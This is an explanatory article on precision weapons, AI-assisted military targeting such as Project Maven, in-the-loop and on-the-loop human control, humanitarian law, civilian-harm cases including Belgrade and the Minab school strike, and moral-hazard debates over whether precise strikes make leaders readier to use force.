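# Precision weapons, human dignity and human judgement in military AI

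## What are precision weapons, AI targeting and human judgement?

Precision weapons are bombs, missiles, rockets and shells that correct their own course in flight to hit a chosen point. AI targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to help armed forces find, rank and attack targets. The AI is mostly software that has learned from large collections of images, signals or text. Human judgement is a person's own weighing of facts, law and moral reasons before anyone uses force, which involves more than pressing a key to approve what a machine has proposed. Guided weapons probably go back to the Second World War, and computer programs have helped military planners since the 1970s. Since the late 2010s, armed forces have also used AI to work out what to shoot at, in programmes such as the US Project Maven.

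### Two senses of a precise strike

The US Department of Defense defines a precision-guided munition as a guided weapon "intended to destroy a point target and minimize collateral damage". Collateral damage is the military term for incidental harm to civilians and their property. Such a weapon can change its flight path to correct for aiming errors or weather, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). It does so using some mix of motion sensors, satellite positioning, and seekers that home in on laser light or radar reflections.

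Engineers measure a bomb's accuracy by its "circular error probable", the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the bombs fall. The encyclopedia entry *Precision-Guided Munitions* puts it at 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) for bombing in the Second World War and 6 feet (about 2 metres) for the Gulf War of 1991. USNI News' *Report to Congress on Precision-Guided Munitions* (2020) gives a reported accuracy of under 3 metres. However, half of the bombs still land outside the circle, and a large warhead kills well beyond two or three metres even when it lands exactly on its aim point.

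A larger limit is that accurate guidance cannot correct a mistake in choosing the target. In a hypothetical case, an air force wants to destroy a militia's radio station. An analyst takes the address from a three-year-old file, converts it into coordinates and passes them on. The militia moved out last year, and a clinic now rents the building. The missile lands two metres from its coordinates, a nearly perfect strike by engineering standards, and destroys the clinic. Better guidance would not have prevented this, and a less accurate missile might have missed the building.

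A "precise strike" can mean that the weapon hit its aim point or that people chose the right aim point. Public discussion mixes the two meanings. According to the Congressional Research Service, the word "precision" came over time to cover the intelligence, planning and decisions behind a strike as well as the weapon's accuracy. It is safer to use the word only for accuracy and to ask separately whether the target was the right one.

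The invented case has a close real parallel. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a military procurement headquarters about 300 metres away. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, gave Congress the CIA's account of the error. An intelligence officer had the target's street address but not its coordinates, and estimated them with a land-navigation technique too imprecise for aerial targeting. Military and intelligence databases still listed the embassy at its old site about four miles away, so the check for sensitive buildings nearby found nothing. Later reviewers compared the coordinates with a database entry that contained the same mistake. Hamre (1999), then the deputy secretary of defense, said "we had the target located in the wrong building" and that he knew of no other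 such failure in the campaign.

On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) discusses press reports of a preliminary US military finding that American forces were responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data.

### The targeting cycle

The Belgrade error did not involve AI, but it arose in locating a target, searching databases and reviewing a proposal, tasks that armed forces increasingly give to software. These tasks are part of the targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain. The cycle runs from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result.

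The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff use the commander's objectives to draw up a list of targets, rank them, match weapons to them and assign forces. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. In both cases the attack follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

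To *find* is to detect something that might be a target. Staff then decide whether to pursue it, keep watching, discard it or add it to a list of places that forces must not strike. AI is used at this stage for detection. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* describes an image-recognition platform, Avengers, that processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms, though that figure would matter most to a civilian in the footage.

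To *fix* an object is to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. AI supports this step through data fusion, which merges many sources into one picture. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform from the US company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. To *track* a target is to keep it under observation. If the sensors lose it, staff have to fix it again. Software that analyses video continuously can do much of this watching.

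Most of the judgement happens in the step that soldiers call *target*. Staff check that the proposed attack fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot). They estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the attack. AI can help estimate the harm and choose the weapon; one US start-up has advertised a chatbot for picking the munition. AI can also rank targets, often well before this step, when staff draw up their lists. Lavender, an Israeli database, reportedly scores people by their phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of residence, and puts forward those with the highest scores for possible attack.

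To *engage* is to give the order and attack. AI is used here in the final approach, where it keeps a drone heading for the target its operator has already picked if jamming cuts the radio link. Manufacturers call this "last mile" autonomy. To *assess* is to establish what the strike did and decide whether to repeat it. Software can help by detecting damage in images taken afterwards.

These systems are attractive largely because they are fast. According to the Ukrainian ministry, when people coordinated by hand, 15 to 20 minutes or more could pass between an observer spotting a target and the guns opening fire, and AI mainly helps by shortening every step without replacing any. The steps can also run in parallel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost at once, then attack after a much shorter approval process. A commander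 could in principle use the time saved in finding a target to check it, but could equally use it to pursue the next target.

### Software that advises and weapons that attack

AI takes two main forms in the targeting cycle. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the attack decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two. Decision support can be used in almost every part of the cycle, whereas autonomous weapons are used only to carry out the attack.

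Autonomous weapons and decision support also differ in what the human decides. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance and in general terms, for example to attack radars of a certain type within a certain area for the next two hours. The weapon then strikes whatever its sensors match to that description, so the operator may not know which object it will strike, or when and where. With decision support, someone decides whether to attack a particular building or person.

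An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle will attack the car unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. This human check is a safeguard, but it is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite reasons to doubt it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves recommendations.

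The boundary is blurred in other ways too. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system decides, so the same equipment can fall on either side of the line depending on its setting. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons, though landmines need no AI, while many drones are simply remote-controlled aircraft. States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and some analysts want a wider one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

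### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role by its place relative to a "loop", a cycle of decision and action. The usual definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human *in* the loop, the machine can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, the machine does both while an operator supervises and can override it. With humans *out of* the loop, it acts without any human input. A Patriot crew in manual mode is in the loop, and a crew supervising auto-fire is on it. Human Rights Watch added that where supervision is very limited, a weapon with a human on the loop is in effect one with no human at all, a proviso that later users of the terms often drop.

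DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* for abandoning these labels. DiNapoli's first objection is that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop describes. A driver using adaptive cruise control, who steers and sets the speed, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no standard for the quality of the human contribution. An officer who studies a target file for an hour and one who glances at a screen and clicks are both in the loop.

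This vagueness has practical consequences. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, revealed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. Its drafters expect to move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", which would shift the human from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions count as critical.

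Human control is a person's practical power to direct, limit and stop a weapon or an attack. Human judgement is the deliberation that ought to come before the use of force. A person can have either without the other. An operator with an abort switch but no information about the target has control but no basis for judgement. A commander can weigh an attack carefully and then give up control by launching a missile that nobody can recall. US policy relies on judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than the manual control that press reports often suppose it requires.

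### The law on fighting and the law on going to war

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever technology the parties use. Three of its rules bear directly on targeting:

- **Distinction**: attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects as such.
- **Proportionality**: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.
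- **Precautions**: take feasible steps, such as checking a target, to spare civilians.

The main treaty is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the same rules as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

In the clinic example, distinction forbids an attack on the clinic, but the officers believed they were attacking a radio station. The legal question is then largely about precautions, and whether the officers did what was feasible to verify the address. Relying on a three-year-old file is hard to defend when there are days to spare, though it might be easier to defend for a unit under fire. Human Rights Watch made this argument about Minab, treating the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Proportionality would not have protected the clinic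 either, because the rule concerns expected harm, and officers who do not know a clinic is there expect little. A single bad record can therefore defeat distinction, precautions and proportionality, even when the weapon's guidance is accurate.

People remain responsible for these assessments with both kinds of system. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make the assessment before activating it, and the assessment may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. The user of a decision-support system faces the question of how far the law allows them to rely on a recommendation whose basis may be impossible to reconstruct.

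A separate body of law governs the decision to go to war. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the authorisation of the Security Council. Lawyers apply these rules separately from the rules on fighting, so an invasion can be illegal even if the invading army spares civilians, and soldiers defending their country against it can still commit war crimes. The claim that AI makes strikes more precise is about how wars are fought and has no bearing on whether a state was entitled to start one.

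### Three disputes

Precision may still affect how readily states fight, which is the first point of dispute. Its defenders expect fewer civilian deaths from each strike. Critics answer that leaders choose force more easily when it appears clean and seems to carry little risk. Human Rights Watch made an early version of this argument in 2012, saying that political leaders would resort to force more easily if their own troops faced no danger, and that the burden of war would shift to civilians. The dispute concerns both the threshold for force, meaning how strong the case for violence must look before leaders choose it, and the number of strikes once a war has begun. Defenders could be right about the harm from each strike, and critics about how often force is used. If harm per strike falls by half while the number of strikes triples, total harm rises by half.

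States also disagree over limits, and observers disagree over why so many states resist them. Some governments hold that existing law is enough. Others fear that a rival will ignore any limits they accept, or object to outsiders deciding which weapons they may own. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that a November 2026 conference under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, ended with plans for two more years of expert work and no binding rules.

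The last dispute is about what human judgement is for. Some people value it because humans can catch errors. The Belgrade bombing gives this view mixed support. A person misplaced the target, but another officer, who had no part in the selection, remembered that the headquarters stood a block away and telephoned a warning three days before the bombing, to no effect. If catching errors is the only purpose, the case for human judgement weakens as machines become more accurate. Others want a human decision so that someone can answer for a wrongful death, or because they think that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates the dignity of the person killed. On the dignity view, the choice would be wrong to leave to a machine even if it never misidentified a target.

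## Does AI targeting spare civilians?

The humanitarian case for AI targeting starts from the fact that people often attack the wrong target without it, as they did in Belgrade. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson has written a history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, she recalls that Maven's backers hoped AI would make targeting more accurate and protect civilians as well as US and allied troops. The Marine colonel who ran the programme used this argument to win over the leaders of Clarifai, a New York start-up where some staff did not want to work on weapons.

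Supporters argue that AI targeting can spare civilians in several ways. Software can examine every frame of a video, so it may pick out a child at the edge of the picture whom an analyst overlooks. It can compare a proposed target with recent satellite images and lists of schools and hospitals, and repeat the check just before launch. It does not get tired or afraid. A soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a fast-approaching car to save their own life, but a machine can wait, because losing it costs only money. And a commander who knows which room a fighter is in, and not just which house, can choose a small warhead instead of one that might destroy the whole house.

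Most of these benefits depend on more than good software. The point about fear applies mainly to autonomous weapons that replace a soldier in danger. It applies little to staff who approve targets from a distant headquarters, and with a decision-support system a tired person still makes the decision. Small warheads help only if the military has them and chooses to use them. Commanders also have to order extra checks and act on the results, though they could use the same time to attack more targets. Better detection is the easiest benefit to measure, and some figures exist for Maven.

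### Project Maven, from drone video to target lists

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Its first task was the narrow one of marking people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Drones were recording more than analysts could watch, and Newsmax describes operators searching frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. Maven's contractors trained computer-vision models on large collections of images and video, then ran them on new footage. Google was an early partner but let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. The data company Palantir later became the main contractor.

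The early models struggled, partly because an object might occupy as few as three pixels. Manson says that practised analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket but the algorithms could not. The programme had hoped to tell men, women and children apart, but in one early case Microsoft, another contractor, gave up on finer categories and had its model sort objects into only people and vehicles. A model that marks only "person" is of little use for applying the rule of distinction. The algorithms improved later, notably while the US was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment from 2022. Manson reports that US staff once passed on the position of what they took to be a mobile missile launcher, and that Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later.

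Today "Maven" usually means the Maven Smart System, the decision-support system that Palantir built to combine these detections with other intelligence. It shows them on a map, suggests targets, helps staff rank them and proposes weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes staff planning a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude has contributed. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents, while Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications.

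According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the US military used the system throughout its 2026 campaign against Iran and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

### What the accuracy figures measure

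Military Times reports that, in Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The first generation of models had also scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%, according to passages from Manson's book relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). These figures are at least two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy. They are still evidence against any claim that it already outperformed analysts when US forces first used it in combat.

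A single accuracy percentage also does not distinguish between missing a military vehicle and marking a civilian vehicle as military, the error that matters most to civilians. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 10 are military. A detector that finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly marks 5% of the other 990 will produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. Its makers could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although about 85% of the vehicles it marked would be civilian. Analysts misidentify vehicles too, so the useful comparison is with people who watch the same road.

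The software's confidence rating may not be a reliable guide to its accuracy. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting AI was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence rating was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Even a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most US surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the occupants as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his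 right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. On this account, Maven worked as its designers intended because it detected a real vehicle, but whether the men inside were fighters was a separate question. Without the detection, US forces might never have had to answer it. Wider surveillance brings more civilians, as well as more fighters, to the attention of people with weapons.

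### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) follows Manson in dating the system's arrival, at Baledogle airbase, to December 2017. Bot Mutiny sets out the casualty figures from Airwars, a London-based group that documents civilian harm from open sources. The last row of the table shows deaths divided by strikes.

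| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

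The rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era limits (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower levels of command. Changes like these could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each one without any AI. Because the designation came about nine months before Maven, the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the software.

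Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. So outsiders cannot tell how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is accurate but limited, because looser rules could have caused the whole increase or hidden a benefit from the software.

The death counts are also uncertain. In February 2020, Airwars estimated that 71 to 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two deaths, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The minimums in the 2026 comparison total 104 for only four of those years, so Airwars has evidently raised its count since.

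### How a school stayed on the target list

Journalists have reconstructed the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab in much more detail. The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that a wall separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and the school later had its own website.

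NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. Some intelligence analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019, but they logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official similarly said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the finding never reached the staff who develop targets.

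Staff had little time to find the mistake. After negotiations with Iran collapsed, they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The site entered Maven with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it and remained highly confident in its classification. As in Belgrade, additional reviewers gave little protection because they had the same wrong information.

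Other safeguards had weakened by then. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon office that was updating the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike, though the rules did not require such a review.

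On the morning of 28 February 2026, as the first bombs fell on Tehran, teachers at a school in Minab began phoning parents to collect their children. At least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy next to it. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first, according to Airwars (2026).

### Whether AI could have caught the error

Within weeks, some insiders argued that more AI might have saved the school. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said in March that human analysts had missed visible changes in the satellite images or had failed to enter what they knew in the targeting database. Albergotti thought AI would probably not have made this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, and software that compares old and new images could have detected the new walls and the separate entrance. Reviewers who noticed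 an anomaly would normally have asked for such a comparison, but Albergotti could not find out whether anyone did.

Later reporting gave software a larger role. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

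These accounts conflict over whether the software gave any warning, but none describes an AI choosing the school independently or misreading an image of it. The error was in a record that people had failed to update, and Maven passed the error on quickly. Former officials gave O'Connor (2026) a similar account of the wider campaign in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. They said the systems largely did what their programmers intended, and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

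It is still plausible that AI could have caught the error. Signs of a school were visible in commercial satellite images and on the internet, and Palantir has since modified Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. But such a check works only if someone runs it and then takes the target off the list. If CNN's sources are right, staff did not act on a much simpler reminder that their information was old. They might not have acted on a more sophisticated warning either, particularly if the system had also flagged dozens of sites that turned out to be military.

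### Official findings and the death toll

NPR has confirmed the Pentagon's preliminary finding of US responsibility, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The government has not publicly accepted that finding, and in June Trump said "I don't think it was us." Officials have described the full investigation as nearly complete for several months. In October they planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. That article, again from Bloomberg, reports that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. By comparison, when a US missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

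UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and they said this failure "went beyond negligence", NDTV reports.

Published death tolls vary, but the best-supported figure is at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Airwars identified all 157 by name, in a record last updated in October 2026. Iranian state media first reported 168 dead, which some outlets later misreported as 168 children. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor cut the official total to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Many reports use an estimate of 120 children, which matches the prosecutor's count of pupils. Airwars may have reached 123 because it counted children rather than pupils.

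### The data that a fair test would need

Minab drew attention because so many children died there, so it cannot show how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong or prevents a mistake. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. People can judge cars this way by comparing accidents with the distance driven, but no such figures are public for strikes.

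A fair test would first need a record, for every strike, of whether AI helped, at which step of the targeting cycle and in which version. The US military may not keep one. On the night of 2–3 February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven had helped to identify them, as Airwars reports. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first known civilian to die in strikes the US had acknowledged as AI-assisted. The military has since accepted that it "more likely than not" killed two civilians in that strike, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. But Central Command later said it "did not know" what part AI had played.

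Researchers would also need comparable strikes without AI, under the same rules of engagement and against similar targets in similar terrain. An armed force could create this comparison by giving a new system to some units before others, in an order unrelated to how dangerous their areas are, and tracking all the units over the same months. Researchers would have to count total deaths as well as deaths per strike, since the Somalia figures changed mainly with the number of strikes.

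Casualty figures alone would leave out much of the benefit that AI's defenders expect. If software finds a clinic among the proposed targets and staff remove it, monitoring groups have no deaths to record. A test of whether AI targeting spares civilians would therefore have to count the targets that staff rejected and record their reasons. Tests of detection would have to report false alarms separately from misses, in good and bad weather, for the software alone, analysts alone, and analysts using the software.

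Finally, official and independent investigators would have to examine the same strikes, because their counts for Somalia were so far apart. In a report that Congress requires, the Pentagon has already accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If the Pentagon also included AI's role in each strike and listed the strikes that killed no civilians, outsiders could make a first comparison.

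## Does the promise of precise strikes make leaders readier to use force?

Precise weapons may lead leaders to start wars they would otherwise have avoided, an effect that even a perfect count of the deaths from each strike would miss. Critics of armed drones raised this worry more than a decade ago, and Pope Leo XIV has said that AI weapons make war more feasible. Most of the research still concerns drones, whose pilots sit far from the fighting. It is relevant to AI targeting because AI also helps armed forces attack from a distance, with fewer of their own people in danger and, its backers hope, fewer civilian deaths.

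### The moral hazard argument

Economists use "moral hazard" for the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else bears the consequences, as when a fully insured driver stops locking the car. In the version about war, a leader who expects heavy losses needs a strong reason to fight, because voters dislike seeing their soldiers killed. Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger remove much of that political risk. Weapons that promise few civilian deaths reduce it further, because they weaken the objections of allies and of voters at home. Smaller expected gains can then be enough to justify using force.

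If the promise of precise strikes does make leaders readier to use force, the additional wars will be ones they would previously have thought not worth fighting, so the reasons for them will tend to be weaker than the reasons for wars the country would have fought anyway. Much of the harm will remain, but it will fall on people in the country under attack, who cannot vote the leader out.

The best-known argument that drones make leaders readier to use force comes from the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a monograph for the US Army War College, quote their claim that drones "create a 'moral hazard' by shielding US citizens, politicians, and soldiers" from risk. Kaag and Kreps feared that leaders would in practice no longer need the public's permission to go to war. In a 2012 essay, quoted in Foreign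 Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*, they also argued that drone strikes are technically very specific while terms such as "terrorist" and "enemy combatant" are vague, and that the weapon's accuracy may make officials lax about who should be a target. Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, argues that the ease of using drones tempts states to strike more often and to relax their rules. In Walzer's view, the United States did relax its rules, by presidential decision and without public debate.

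In *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*, Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun expected drones to make small attacks more likely but major wars less likely, since a state with a small military option has less need of a large one. They followed Walzer in separating actual warfare, such as an invasion, from force short of war, such as a no-fly zone or a pinpoint missile strike. They worried that officials would skip non-lethal steps, such as surveillance or arrest, and that a reputation for accuracy would let governments present a strike as something less serious than war. They therefore proposed judging any limited strike partly by how likely it is to escalate.

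All these versions assume that the prospect of dead soldiers holds leaders back, which some researchers doubt. Christopher Gelpi and colleagues found that the public's support for a continuing war depends more on whether it expects success than on the number of casualties. Charles Hyde called casualty aversion a myth, but he also found strong evidence that US politicians and senior officers believe in it. The argument depends only on that belief. Gelpi's finding may also strengthen the case against AI targeting, because AI offers the prospect of quick success as well as low losses.

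### When cheaper force does more harm

Even if precise weapons make leaders readier to use force, total harm may fall because each use may do less damage. Suppose a state uses force N times in a decade, with average harm h each time. If new weapons multiply the number of uses by k and cut the average harm by a share r, total harm changes from N × h to kN × (1 − r)h. It rises when k(1 − r) is greater than 1.

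If precision cuts the harm from each use of force by 20%, total harm rises once leaders use force more than 1.25 times as often. If it cuts harm by half, they would have to use force more than twice as often, and if by 80%, more than five times. The critics' case is therefore harder to make the larger the humanitarian benefit is. The available evidence does not establish how much AI targeting reduces harm. Leaders also base their decisions on expected harm, which can be lower than the harm civilians suffer. If planners promise a 50% cut and leaders respond by using force 1.6 times as often, they expect total harm to fall by 20%. If the real cut is only 20%, total harm rises by 28%.

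Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, suggests a way to think about k. Economists measure how strongly people respond to a price by its elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. One could in principle measure the elasticity of going to war with respect to its cost, and Ord notes that such values typically lie between zero and one. This would be reassuring if leaders weighed every death equally. With an elasticity of 0.5, new weapons that cut deaths per war by 10% would lead to 5% more wars, and total deaths would fall by about 5%.

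But leaders do not weigh every death equally. Suppose a war kills 100 of the attacker's soldiers and 900 foreign civilians. Remote weapons save all the soldiers and none of the civilians, so deaths per war fall by 10%. A leader who counts only the soldiers sees a 100% fall. With the same elasticity of 0.5, that leader fights 50% more wars, and total deaths rise by 35%. The moral hazard comes from the gap between the deaths that matter politically and the deaths that occur. So precision that actually spares civilians is less open to the objection than remoteness that spares only the attacker.

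Ord thinks the argument has considerable force but adds several qualifications. Some wars may be worth fighting, such as an intervention to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and weapons that make force easier to use would make those wars easier too. The advantage may also be temporary, because rivals acquire the same weapons and war becomes harder again. Any estimate of a new weapon's effect also depends on what it replaces. Drones may well do less harm than the bombers of earlier wars but more than soldiers on the ground, who can see whom they are shooting at. Even the comparison with soldiers is uncertain. Ord cites figures compiled by Avery Plaw for Pakistan between 2004 and 2010, in which drones killed 17 intended targets for each civilian, compared with 4 for Pakistan's special forces and 3 for its army.

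### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser, by contrast, defends drones using what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that a commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal must not expose them to danger that the goal does not require. By this principle, sending a pilot over enemy territory is wrong if a drone can do the job as well. He adds that an operator in no danger never has to fire in self-defence, so an armed force can impose stricter rules for protecting civilians.

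This principle is a strong answer to the view that soldiers should face danger for the sake of fairness. It works less well against the moral hazard argument because it applies only once the goal is a good one, and Kaag and Kreps worry that safe weapons lead governments to choose bad goals. The principle and the worry can both be right, since a government may owe its pilots the safest available aircraft while its legislature has all the more reason to examine why the government wants to send them.

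Strawser also objects that the argument would count against every useful military technology, since each one reduces its owner's losses in war. Ord accepts that it does. Battlefield medicine saves soldiers' lives, so it too has probably led to more wars, and this effect may be permanent because medicine still reduces losses when both sides have it. Few people would ban field hospitals for that reason. The comparison shows that a large enough benefit could outweigh a higher risk of war, but it does not show that the higher risk is harmless.

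Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu welcome a lower threshold for using force. They argue that states often refuse to stop mass killings abroad because they would lose soldiers for no strategic gain, and that remote weapons might make them willing to intervene. That depends partly on how the public reacts, which researchers have tested.

### Experiments on public support

Walsh and Schulzke ran the main early test in the United States in 2015. They recruited more than 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each a mock news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, or protecting a government from violent overthrow). About 300 people read each of the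 12 versions. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk. In the air-strike stories, the target was thought to have no weapons that could hit aircraft. The ground-troop stories left readers to judge the danger for themselves.

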